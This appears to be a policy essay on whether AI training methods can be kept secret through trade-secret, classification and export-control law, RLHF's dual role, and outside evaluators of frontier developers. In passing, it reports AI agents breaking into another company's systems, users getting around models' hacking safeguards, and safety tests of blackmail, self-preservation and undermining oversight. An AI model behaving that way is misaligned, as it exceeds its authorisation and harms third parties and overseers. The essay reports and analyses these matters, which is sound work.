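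The theft of written conversation is better documented. In July 2024 The New York Times reported that a hacker had broken into OpenAI's internal messaging system early in 2023 and taken details from a forum where employees discussed the company's technology, but had not reached the systems where OpenAI builds its models. OpenAI told its staff and board at the time but not the public. Outsiders still do not know which methods, if any, the hacker learned.

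### OpenAI's dismissals in 2024

Companies sometimes punish people for talking, but the known cases show little about how methods spread. In April 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI had fired researchers Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for allegedly leaking information.

Aschenbrenner gave his account on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast that June. He said he had written a document about the safety and security measures needed on the way to advanced AI, removed anything sensitive, and sent it to three outside researchers for comments, which he described as normal practice at OpenAI at the time. He said that when he asked what had been confidential, the company pointed to a line about planning for artificial general intelligence by 2027 or 2028, which he considered already public. He also said that OpenAI had earlier warned him over a memo to board members, in which he called the company's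 protection against foreign theft inadequate, and that it cited the memo as a reason for firing him rather than warning him again. OpenAI has denied that his security concerns led to his departure.

If Aschenbrenner is right, he leaked a date rather than a training method. OpenAI has not published the document, so outsiders cannot check this. His dismissal, like those of the three safety researchers in October 2026, is therefore better evidence of how broadly OpenAI defines confidential information than of how competitors learn its secrets.

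The public record is also biased towards leaks that reach reporters. An engineer who hears a useful remark from a friend at another company has no reason to write down where it came from, and may soon remember it as their own idea. The public record contains no documented case of a training method passing between two frontier developers in conversation. Li's presentation at OpenAI may be the closest case, but xAI did not file the slides with its complaint.

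## Classifying or export-controlling algorithms

Trade secret law leaves the owner of a method free to publish it. A government that considers the method dangerous, or too useful to a foreign rival, may want to forbid disclosure even if the owner wants to publish. The United States has tried this with hydrogen bombs and cryptography, using classification, secrecy orders on patents, and export controls. So far it has applied only export controls to AI, which cover chips and briefly covered finished models.

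### Information that is secret from birth

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 restricts all information about the design and manufacture of nuclear weapons from the moment anyone conceives it, whereas most government secrets begin when an official classifies a document. Lawyers call such information "born secret". *Born Classified* (Goodale, 1979) explained that the government has to show only that the information fits the Act's definition and that the publisher had the knowledge the Act requires, not that anybody had classified or leaked the information. A physicist who works out a bomb design alone at home therefore cannot legally publish it.

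The government tested this rule in 1979 against *The Progressive*, a small monthly magazine. Howard Morland, a freelance writer without a security clearance, had pieced together how a hydrogen bomb works from unclassified reading and interviews. On 9 March Judge Robert Warren of the US District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin temporarily barred the magazine from publishing Morland's article. He extended the ban later that month in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979). Warren accepted that the article was not a do-it-yourself guide, but he thought it could help a medium-sized country get a hydrogen bomb sooner. He also reasoned that wrongly allowing publication could be far worse than wrongly blocking it.

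The magazine went back to court and argued that the article's three key ideas (separate stages, compression and radiation coupling) were already public. The US District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin kept the ban in place. In September, a Madison newspaper printed a letter from another amateur, Charles Hansen, that revealed much the same information, and the government dropped the case. Morland's article appeared in the November issue, according to EBSCO. The ban had lasted a little over six months, and no higher court decided whether the born-secret rule is constitutional.

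### Secrecy orders and voluntary review

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 permanently authorized the kind of wartime patent secrecy order that Gross studied. The Patent Office shows sensitive applications to defence agencies. If an agency objects to disclosure, the office withholds the patent and orders the inventor to keep the invention secret for a year, and it can renew the order.

In October 1977, a foundation linked to the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee applied for a patent on an encryption device invented by George Davida, a computer scientist there. Six months later, according to the National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), Davida received a secrecy order forbidding him to tell anyone but federal agents how it worked. He faced up to two years in prison if he disobeyed. The university protested publicly, and officials lifted the order within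 about two months. A later report to US Congress found that no court had reviewed a secrecy order or tested the Invention Secrecy Act against the First Amendment.

The Act covers only inventors who apply for patents, so the Patent Office cannot use it to suppress a training recipe that an AI developer keeps to itself.

Around the same time, an NSA employee wrote unofficially to the engineers' society IEEE that a conference talk by Martin Hellman's group at Stanford could break export rules, according to the National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996). Stanford's lawyer thought that publishing was legal, and the talk went ahead. In 1978, government lawyers concluded that the rules were unconstitutional where they required scientists to get permission before disclosing their own ideas. The website Secure Messaging Apps quotes part of their opinion.

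The NSA then negotiated, and a study group of academics, officials and business people agreed on a voluntary system in which cryptographers could send the agency their papers before publication. The agency could ask for changes, and authors could refuse. Its director, Bobby Inman, later presented the system to Congress as a model, according to Technology's Stories' *Regulating Contested Reality*. Davida sat on the study group and dissented. The system gave the NSA an early look at American work but no influence over researchers abroad, such as Biham and Shamir in Israel, who published the attack that IBM had kept secret.

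### Source code as speech

Export controls on encryption worked against products. For most of the 1990s, American companies could not freely sell strong encryption abroad. The rules made much less sense for ideas. In 1994 the State Department told an engineer, Phil Karn, that he could export a textbook containing encryption programs without a licence, but would need one for a floppy disk with the same programs.

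Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish it with a paper. The State Department said he needed a licence, and he sued in 1995. In *Bernstein v. United States*, a district court held that source code, the human-readable form of a program, is speech. An appeals court agreed in 1999 by two votes to one. It found that cryptographers use source code to explain ideas to each other, and that the licensing system was a prior restraint, a requirement to get official permission before speaking. It also objected that officials had no firm deadline for deciding and that applicants could not challenge a refusal in court.

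The ruling does not bind other courts because the appeals court withdrew it to rehear the case with more judges. The government relaxed the rules in January 2000, before the rehearing, and publishers of encryption source code then mostly just had to notify officials. That year another appeals court held, in *Junger v. Daley*, that source code is protected speech but that judges may also consider what the program does.

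Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, apply these cases to language models. Engineers write, read and discuss training code much as cryptographers discussed Snuffle, so the First Amendment probably protects it. Nobody discusses a model's trillions of weights one by one, and they instruct a machine, so they resemble object code, the machine-readable form that the *Bernstein* ruling did not protect. If this argument is right, the government can restrict weights more easily than methods, even though weights are already easier to guard. Mark and Scher add that commercial research may get less protection than academic research. A court could well side with the government if it restricted a company's private code.

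### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the AI Diffusion Rule. It limited chip exports to most of the world and, for the first time, controlled model weights.

The weights control covered closed models trained with at least 10^26 arithmetic operations, counting later fine-tuning. BIS did not think any existing model met that threshold yet. Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* reports that exporters would need a licence for every country, and that officials would normally refuse one except for a short list of close allies. BIS (2025) also claimed authority over weights that anybody trained abroad in data centres using controlled American chips. The rule exempted published weights, and closed weights from any model trained with less compute than the largest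 open-weight one. A company could also fine-tune an open-weight model without triggering the control, as long as the extra training stayed within 10^25 operations or 10 percent of the total, whichever was higher.

Mondaq notes that the control on model weights did not necessarily cover a model's architecture and supporting code. The main reason is probably practical. Weights are a file, and an official can ask how many operations went into making them, but no similar count separates a dangerous method from a harmless one. A control on methods would also have raised problems under the precedents on free speech.

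Because the rule left out methods, its threshold weakened as methods improved. If methods improve threefold a year, a model that took 10^26 operations to train in January 2025 would take about 3.3 × 10^25 a year later, well under the limit. Epoch AI's speculative estimate for GPT-5, released in August 2025, was 6.6 × 10^25. By that estimate, the rule would not have covered one of the strongest models in the world.

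Nobody ever had to comply with the rule, because on 13 May 2025, two days before the compliance date, the Trump administration said it would withdraw the rule and not enforce it. It argued that the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with other countries, according to Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls*. BIS did not formally remove the rule until 19 November 2026, when a new rule on chips also deleted the weights control, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

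### When a conversation is an export

American export law covers know-how, which it calls "technology", as well as goods. Releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. Lawyers call this a "deemed export".

Suppose BIS put a particular reinforcement learning method on its control list, and an American researcher in San Francisco sketched it on a whiteboard for a colleague who is a Chinese citizen on a work visa. The law would treat the sketch as an export to China, and her employer would need a licence beforehand. If the colleague had a green card, her employer would not need a licence. If he had since become a Canadian citizen, the sketch would count as an export to Canada, because the law considers only his most recent citizenship.

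The rules don't apply to published technology, so if the researcher had first put the method on a public website, she could explain it to anyone. She would still need a licence to share any settings she had left off the website. Basic research intended for publication is also exempt, which covers most university work. A company's unpublished recipe qualifies for neither exemption. The company could therefore publish a method without a licence but would need one to share it privately with a Chinese engineer. However, a company that values a method will rarely publish it just to avoid needing a licence.

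A conversation about methods of training language models currently needs no export licence, because the control list has no entry for such methods. Even the Diffusion Rule, which covered model weights, waived the deemed-export requirement for some permanent employees.

BIS can add narrow entries to its export control list. In January 2020, it restricted a type of software that trains neural networks to identify objects in satellite and aerial images. The November 2026 rule covers advanced chips and their associated software and technology. Exporters now need a licence to send such chips to any data centre that rents Chinese companies more than 12 million units of processing performance, equal to about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The rule is meant to keep Chinese developers short of compute, which makes their methods less useful, but it does not stop anyone from telling them how to train a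 model.

### The order to Anthropic

The government can also act without writing a general rule. On 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it could not provide two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any foreign person, including its own foreign staff. According to the America First Policy Institute's *Under the Radar*, Lutnick had learned that users could get around the safeguards on the models' hacking abilities. Anthropic switched the models off for every customer. Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, calls the order the first known American use of export powers of this kind. The firm reports that Anthropic considered the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position.

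Commerce restored access for selected partners and their foreign employees on 26 June and lifted the restrictions on Fable 5 on 30 June. The order named two models, so it did not cover any successor that Anthropic was training. The institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, calls this a loophole, since foreign staff could have used a newer and stronger model. A control on methods would have this problem more often, because researchers change a method every few weeks.

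The order rested on powers related to the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which largely exempts export decisions from the procedures that bind other agencies. Cremean (2025) expects courts to keep upholding such decisions, but no one has tested that expectation in court with an order restricting what researchers may tell each other.

### Proposals from 2024 to 2026

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner predicted that the government would take over the most advanced AI work by 2027 or 2028 and move the core researchers into a secure facility. The bipartisan ENFORCE Act, proposed in Congress in 2024, would have given the Commerce Department explicit power to control exports of AI systems and to stop Americans from helping foreigners build risky ones. A stricter bill from Senator Josh Hawley in January 2025 would have banned Americans from exporting AI technology or intellectual property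 to China and from doing AI research with Chinese institutions, with prison terms of up to 20 years. As far as the public record shows, neither bill has become law.

Mark and Scher describe the most complete legal scheme, modeled on the Atomic Energy Act, although they say they don't specifically endorse making it a priority. Congress would let certain agencies classify types of AI research, including privately funded research, and researchers could publish findings only after the government had declassified them. MIRI, where Scher works, has proposed an international agreement that would cap training compute and ban research into more efficient training. The ban supports the cap, because more efficient methods would let developers train more capable models within the same compute limit.

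Other proposals focus on the models. The America First Policy Institute wants companies to tell the government about their best unreleased models, through testing, compulsory access or monthly reports on their abilities, but doesn't ask them to disclose their training methods. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that export officials should consider what models output to users. If BIS controlled a training method, a chatbot's explanation of it to a user in Beijing could count as an export.

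### Free speech and slow rules

Mark and Scher themselves raise the main legal objection to classifying research. A ban on publishing privately funded work would be a classic prior restraint, which American courts presume unconstitutional. To defend it, the government would have to show that publication threatens direct, immediate and irreparable harm. Warren thought a hydrogen bomb article met a similar test. The government would find it much harder to show such harm from a method that halves the cost of training, because the harm depends on what somebody later builds with it.

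The government can restrict some publication through agreements, despite the First Amendment. In 1980, the Supreme Court upheld one that required a former CIA officer to submit his writing for review. The government could make similar agreements a condition of contracts or of access to its computers. Companies can already forbid their own staff to publish, because the First Amendment restrains only the government. Classification would add most when a company wants to publish and the government objects, as in the *Progressive* case, but constitutional protection is also strongest then.

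Secrecy laws are awkward to enforce even when they are clear, because prosecutors may have to reveal more secrets to prove a leak. Officials therefore often handle leaks internally. When Ben-Ami Kadish was arrested in 2008 for passing documents that included restricted nuclear data to an Israeli agent, prosecutors charged him with espionage rather than under the Atomic Energy Act.

Mark and Scher think Congress would have to pass a new law, because courts now expect it to clearly authorize rules of great economic importance. The June 2026 order suggests that export law may reach further than they think, at least until a court objects. Export law still could not stop one American from sharing algorithmic secrets with another.

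Rulemaking is also slow. Ordinarily, the White House budget office can take 90 days to review a draft, the public gets 30 to 60 days to comment, and the final review can take another 90 days. These steps can add up to 210 to 240 days, not counting the time the agency needs to write the rule and answer the comments. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, a method that doubles it stays ahead for about 230 days, so a rule naming that method would arrive about when its advantage ran out. Congress could exempt the agency from most of these steps. A born-secret rule would avoid the delay by covering a whole field in advance, but it would have to separate dangerous AI research from the rest of computer science, and that boundary is far vaguer than the one around nuclear weapon design.

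### Foreign staff, rediscovery and slower research

Controls on methods would affect AI companies' own employees most. The America First Policy Institute says that more than half of the researchers at top AI companies are foreign nationals, and that as many as half of all researchers there may be unvetted Chinese nationals. The second estimate seems high. MacroPolo, another think tank, found that 38 percent of leading AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had earned their first degree in China, but many of them have probably since become citizens or permanent residents.

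The institute sees these researchers as a security risk. The same figures suggest that a strict rule could shut out a large part of the staff who invent the methods, and some would presumably take their knowledge to employers abroad. Licences would reduce these losses. Chip design companies have long applied for them so that foreign engineers can work on controlled technology, and Commerce let Anthropic's partners restore access for foreign staff after two weeks. But a licence for one person and one technology suits a stable product better than a research team that changes direction every month.

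Another objection is that people elsewhere can discover the same algorithms independently. American classification binds only people under American law, and academics independently found GCHQ's secret methods. DeepSeek published the algorithm behind R1 seven months before OpenAI released o1-preview. If Commerce had controlled that algorithm, Americans would have needed a licence to discuss unpublished refinements of a method they could read about in a Chinese paper.

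An episode from 1940 suggests that withholding research results can hold back a competitor. Physicists in America measured how strongly graphite absorbs neutrons, found that it would work well in a reactor, and agreed not to publish. German physicists got the same measurement wrong and turned to heavy water, which they could never obtain in sufficient quantity. A published paper might have corrected them. Keeping AI developers' trials unpublished could have a similar effect, since a competitor that wrongly abandons an idea after a badly run test has no reason to try again. But the physicists kept their secret voluntarily, before the government had any law to enforce it.

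Mark and Scher suggest that nuclear secrecy may have succeeded, since nuclear weapons have been used only twice and no armed group is known to have one. They also say that atomic research depended on discovery, while building the weapons depended on infrastructure. Uranium plants are expensive and easy to spot, so it is unclear how much of this record is due to secrecy and how much to scarce material. In AI, chips would correspond to uranium, and the US government has put most of its effort into controlling them.

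The oldest objection to such controls is that they would harm American research. The National Academies concluded in 1982 that "security through secrecy" would hold back science and weaken the country's technology enough to harm its security. The Reagan administration largely accepted this in 1985, when it decided that basic research should stay unrestricted unless the government classified it. That policy concerned universities, which the government funded to do research and publish it. Frontier developers have already stopped publishing most of what they learn, so classification would disrupt their work less than it would have disrupted the universities'. It would still restrict the remaining communication between teams, and between companies and outside safety researchers.

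### China's controls

China's commerce and science ministries keep a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. To export a technology that needs a licence, a company first applies for a letter of approval and waits up to 30 working days for a decision. It may not start serious negotiations with a foreign buyer until it has the letter, and once the contract is signed it must apply again for a licence.

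In August 2020, while the US government was pressing ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business, China added several AI technologies to its list of restricted exports. One was personalised recommendation based on data analysis, which describes the algorithm that picks TikTok's videos, so ByteDance needed the Chinese government's permission to sell it. When a joint venture took over the American business in January 2026, the plan was for it to retrain the algorithm on American users' data.

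China's technology export catalogue, as revised in July 2025, did not name the training of large language models. The regulations behind it cover transfers through trade, investment or technical cooperation, which may explain why DeepSeek can post its methods online while ByteDance needs a licence to sell one. China also has something close to the US deemed-export rule. Its Export Control Law, in force since December 2020, applies when Chinese citizens or companies provide controlled items to foreigners. Inventions made in China must also pass a secrecy review before anyone applies to patent them abroad.

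Chinese authorities have controlled people more directly. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that officials advised AI specialists against visiting the United States, partly for fear that they would reveal confidential information. Those who went anyway had to report their plans beforehand and say afterwards whom they had met. DeepSeek's staff have also reportedly handed in their passports. Outsiders know of these measures only from the press, so nobody can look up whom they cover or how to appeal. They do cover a case that American rules leave open, since an American researcher who knows a valuable recipe needs no licence to fly to Beijing if the recipe is not on the control list.

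Moving abroad may not free a company from China's technology export rules. Manus, a developer of AI agents with Chinese founders, moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025, and Meta agreed to buy it that December. In January 2026, China's Commerce Ministry said it would examine whether the sale complied with those rules.

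## Human feedback training, and safety research that also improves capability

Any rule that restricts dangerous methods but not safety research needs a way to tell the two apart. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known method that is hard to classify. Its inventors wanted AI systems to do what people intend, and five years later it helped make ChatGPT a commercial success.

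### Comparisons, a reward model and training

Reinforcement learning needs a reward, and nobody can write a formula for "a helpful answer" or even for a good backflip. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind used people's judgements as the source of the reward. A person watched two short clips of a simulated robot or a video game and picked the better one. A neural network called a reward model learned to predict these choices. The control software trained to score well with the reward model, and its new attempts supplied more clips to compare. The robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons took about five hours, which would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage.

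The reward model gives each clip a score r. *B-Pref* (2021), a set of tests for such methods, gives the predicted chance that a person prefers clip A to clip B as

P = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B))

If answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1, the formula gives a 73 percent chance that the person picks A. If the person picks B, training lowers A's score and raises B's. The formula assumes that people err at random, so the reward model also learns their consistent mistakes, such as preferring answers that sound confident.

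OpenAI applied the method to GPT-3 in its 2022 InstructGPT paper. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to sample requests, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on them. The contractors then ranked several of the model's answers to each request, and OpenAI trained a reward model on the rankings. Finally, it used PPO, the algorithm that DeepSeek later simplified, to train the language model to give answers that the reward model scored highly.

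The contractors preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to answers from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. By that measure, human feedback was worth more than a hundredfold increase in size. Applying it to the largest model took less than 2 percent of the compute used to pretrain GPT-3. Scores on some academic tests fell, though OpenAI recovered most of the loss by mixing in some ordinary pretraining. The method could therefore look like a large gain or a small loss in capability, depending on the test.

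### Whether secrecy would have delayed ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and said it had used nearly the same method. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users by January. Some people who were worried about AI risk concluded that a safety technique had started a commercial race.

Christiano defended his work in a 2023 post, *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, arguing that training on good examples works nearly as well as RLHF and that others would increasingly have developed RLHF anyway. A commenter objected that if this was true, the work had also done little for safety, since the benefits would have come anyway. The reply was that doing something sooner matters, but this applies to the harm as well as the benefit.

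The commenters also disagreed about how much RLHF had contributed to ChatGPT. OpenAI had trained one earlier model, text-davinci-002, on answers that reviewers rated highly, and its successor, text-davinci-003, with a reward model. Some commenters saw a modest difference between them, and others found ChatGPT far better at conversation. The comparison is uncertain because OpenAI may also have changed the underlying data. One critic estimated that ChatGPT brought in about $10 billion of extra AI investment. Someone replied that this was only 2 to 5 percent of the critic's own estimate of total investment, and guessed that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed advanced AI by one to four weeks. The critic thought the extra money would go more directly into advanced AI than most investment does. These are all guesses, but even by the critic's figure, the delay seems smaller than the word "race"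 implies.

OpenAI could hardly have kept the basic idea to itself. DeepMind co-authored the research, and researchers had published on learning from preferences by 2012. By the time ChatGPT came out, Anthropic and DeepMind had both described language models trained with human feedback. OpenAI's main competitors therefore had the method, but they lacked evidence that the public wanted the product. One commenter on Christiano's post thought someone else would probably have developed the method, and noted that the team behind ChatGPT, led by John Schulman, already specialised in reinforcement learning.

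Hiding the InstructGPT paper might have delayed smaller developers more, since they relied on published recipes. But it would also have kept outside researchers from studying the method's faults, such as producing models that flatter users or exploit errors in the reward model. Publishing the method in 2017 looks like the right decision, because it was far from being used in any product and safety researchers needed it. The case for publishing the InstructGPT paper in 2022 is weaker, although a competitor could have pieced most of the method together by then.

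### Measuring the overlap

The RLHF dispute depends on what people would have done otherwise, which nobody can observe. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, used data to test whether a model's score on a safety test rises as the model gets better in general. If it does, a company could advertise a bigger model as a safer one, which the researchers call safetywashing.

The researchers collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability. From these they calculated the first principal component, the single combination of scores on which the models differed most. It accounted for about 71 percent of the variation, and they used each model's value on it as its capability score. They then ranked the models by capability score and by each safety test, scored so that higher always meant safer, and calculated the correlation between the rankings. A correlation of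 1 means identical rankings and −1 means opposite ones. For comparison, scores on the mathematics sections of two American college entrance exams, the SAT and ACT, correlate at about 0.82.

| Safety test | What a good score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answers questions on long texts (used to study how people could supervise stronger models) | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
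| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Holds conversations that people would like | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups equally in decisions | 0.33 |
| GCG | Resists automatically generated jailbreaks | −0.28 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids harm and power-seeking in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Does not just repeat the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP (biology) | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

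About half of the tests largely measured general ability, including MT-Bench, which is close to what RLHF optimises. The choice of metric could matter as much as the topic. For example, the Brier score is a common measure of calibration, which is how well a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. The score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy because it also rewards correct answers. A calibration measure that left out that part had a correlation of 0.20.

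With 26 models, a correlation between about −0.39 and 0.39 could easily arise by chance, so the jailbreak result shows only that capability did not clearly help. The models also ranged from half a billion to well over a hundred billion weights, and such a wide spread tends to make correlations look stronger than they would be among leading models.

Newer studies suggest that general ability still behaves much like one quantity. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) found that a single factor explained 79 percent of the variation in frontier models' scores. Safety does not reliably rise with general ability. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests how readily models use dangerous tools, reports a correlation of about 0.10 between safety and users' ratings of general quality. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared models' scores on a hard science test with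 their resistance to attack. Capability explained less than 10 percent of the variation in resistance, and AISI attributes the strength of safeguards mostly to the effort companies put into them.

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows how unstable such figures can be. Among 21 models, those with more general knowledge tended to be worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios (a correlation of −0.44). The correlation shrank to −0.16 when Wang and colleagues extended the test to 40 models. An apparent trade-off between two safety tests (−0.64 among seven models) disappeared among 18. In the study's sample, models of similar ability from different companies also differed in safety, which fits AISI's explanation.

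*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) proposes a fund that would pay only for projects whose measured correlation with capability is below a threshold. Given Wang's results, this looks hard to administer, since a project might pass with one set of models and fail with another. A correlation across finished models also reveals little about whether a research method improves capability. To find that out, researchers have to compare the same model with and without the method, as OpenAI did with InstructGPT, and on more than one kind of test.

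### Arguments over interpretability research

Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a trained network, for example to detect whether a model is hiding its reasons. No standard test measures how much this work helps capability, and Ren and colleagues left interpretability out of their study because it lacked established benchmarks. The dispute over publishing this work has therefore relied on argument and a few examples.

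The case for publishing is that the field is small and needs people to check its findings. Published results are also useful to students and to safety staff at every developer, and they help outsiders judge whether a company understands its own model. The main objection is that people who understand networks better can build better ones. In 2022, for example, researchers designing an alternative to the transformer tested it on a task based on "induction heads", a copying mechanism that Anthropic's interpretability team had described. The test helped them see what their design lacked.

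In a 2023 post, Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan recommended deciding case by case what to publish. Researchers would first show work with high capability potential to a few trusted people, and publish the rest widely. Nate Soares of MIRI supported interpretability research but warned the same year that researchers should be ready to stop publishing it if it succeeded. The transformer example supports caution about specific findings more than general secrecy, because the designers used it as a diagnostic and still had to invent the architecture. Hobbhahn and Chan's rule also requires researchers to predict which findings will help capability, and Ren and colleagues found that such intuitions were poor guides even for safety tests.

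Safety research can aid misuse as well as improve capability. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that better control over a model also helps people who want to misuse it, and asks that alignment papers include a short assessment of that risk. *Position* (2026) warns that alignment methods could serve censors but opposes stopping the research, because badly aligned models already hurt people. Keeping such methods secret would do little to stop a government from censoring through its own developers, because they can use the RLHF papers already published.

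### Ways to share part of the work

Developers can publish a test without revealing how they trained the model they scored with it. When OpenAI announced GPT-4 in March 2023, it reported test results and released Evals, its software for running tests, but did not disclose how it had trained the model. Other people could then measure the model's faults and suggest new tests. Tests give competitors some idea of what a developer is aiming for, but they usually reveal much less than the training method would.

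Developers can also delay release. In February 2019 OpenAI released only a small version of GPT-2, citing the risk of misuse. Two graduate students published their own replica of the full model in August, and OpenAI released the original in November. The delay gave OpenAI and others time to look for misuse, but a comparable model was public after six months.

Companies can also exchange results directly. In early summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's public models. The tests covered flattery, self-preservation, help with misuse and the ability to undermine oversight (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*). Both companies published their findings on 27 August. Anthropic's researchers reported that OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini did as well as or better than Anthropic's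 models overall.

Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models without having to reveal how they trained them. ETCentric's *Anthropic and OpenAI Report Findings of Joint AI Safety Tests* explains that they used the ordinary developer interfaces, with some safety filters relaxed. This exposed few secrets, but neither company could examine the other's unreleased models or training. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* reports that the companies later came close to another agreement.

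Outside evaluators under confidentiality agreements can see more. Anthropic published a risk report in October 2025 together with an independent review by METR (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*). A year later, it gave METR employee-like access for six people. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need permission to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and may publish without approval, subject to redactions they can publicly dispute. METR, in the highest tier, has similar publication rights and much wider access, though not to model architectures, customer data or legally privileged material.

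UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic compared the arrangement to the permanent inspectors whom regulators place in the largest banks. However, bank inspectors have legal powers, and the bank does not choose them.

### Redactions under California's SB 53

Transparency laws also let developers keep secrets. California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk. According to the law firm ZwillGen, they may redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as they can without revealing the protected information, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

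Martinez notes in a law review article that the right to redact covers only published documents. Developers must report serious incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Officials may share these reports with the governor, the legislature and other agencies but must first consider the risk to trade secrets, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The state can therefore learn of incidents that the public does not, which is sensible if officials have the staff to understand the reports.

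### Whether secrecy hides safety problems

Critics worry that a company will call a fact a trade secret because it is embarrassing. Some facts are both embarrassing and legitimately secret, since a detail of how a model was trained may explain why it misbehaves. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported in October 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Amodei had promised a month earlier that evaluators would publish key findings "without editorial control". According to Reuters' sources, the companies feared that embedded evaluators would carry secrets to competitors. One source said the measures under discussion included having company staff watch evaluators at work and stopping them from working at two developers at once.

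Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had previously worked with controlled their own methods and conclusions. It reserved the right to approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve the full text of reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

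The developers' concern is legitimate, because an evaluator who works at several companies, like Mercor, which supplied graded data to competing developers, knows things that each would like to learn about the others. But developers can put pressure on evaluators even without a veto. METR and Redwood Research investigated OpenAI's Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems. Both evaluators stood by their findings and said OpenAI's requests had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They also acknowledged that, when drafting and redacting, they considered the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators again.

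Money may add to the pressure. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture, its first embedded evaluator, and that the two companies already run a joint business group. An open letter from evaluators had asked that embedded evaluators have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess.

Staff may also hesitate to talk to outside evaluators. Balesni and Korbak, two of the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026, believe they lost their jobs over how they communicated with such evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Balesni wrote that former colleagues feared having their phones searched. OpenAI disputed this account and said it was completing contracts with outside assessors. If employees are afraid to talk, evaluators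 who depend on interviews will learn less.

METR's right to publicly dispute a redaction is useful, but readers would learn only that the two sides disagree. An independent referee who could read the withheld passage would help more. Redactions could also expire after about a year, when most training details would be of little use to competitors.

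## When AI agents do the research

METR's evaluators are joining a company where AI agents already do much of the research. An AI agent is a model connected to tools that let it read files, write code and run experiments, and it chooses its next step from the results. Frontier developers run thousands of agents at a time to help build their next models, and the agents need access to many of the secrets that compartments are meant to protect.

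### How much of the work agents do

Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic says its model Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic used a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, no human involvement. "Leading" means AL4, where the model completes most of a task from a general request while a person supervises. More than 90 percent of the work was at AL3 or above, which includes tasks that people direct closely, and none was at AL5. About 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform.

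More recent figures come from Anthropic's filing for a public sale of shares. Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the contributions to the company's code in September, according to Rai's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that agents directed by employees worked six hours in August for every hour the employees worked. In the research groups, the ratio was 19 to 1, according to Financial Express's *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*.

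In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI says it has built an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its research staff were using 3.1 agent-workdays for each human workday. Anthropic's figure is about six times as high, but the two companies probably count agents' hours differently, so the ratio doesn't measure how much more automated Anthropic is. People still intervened in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and agents did very little high-level planning.

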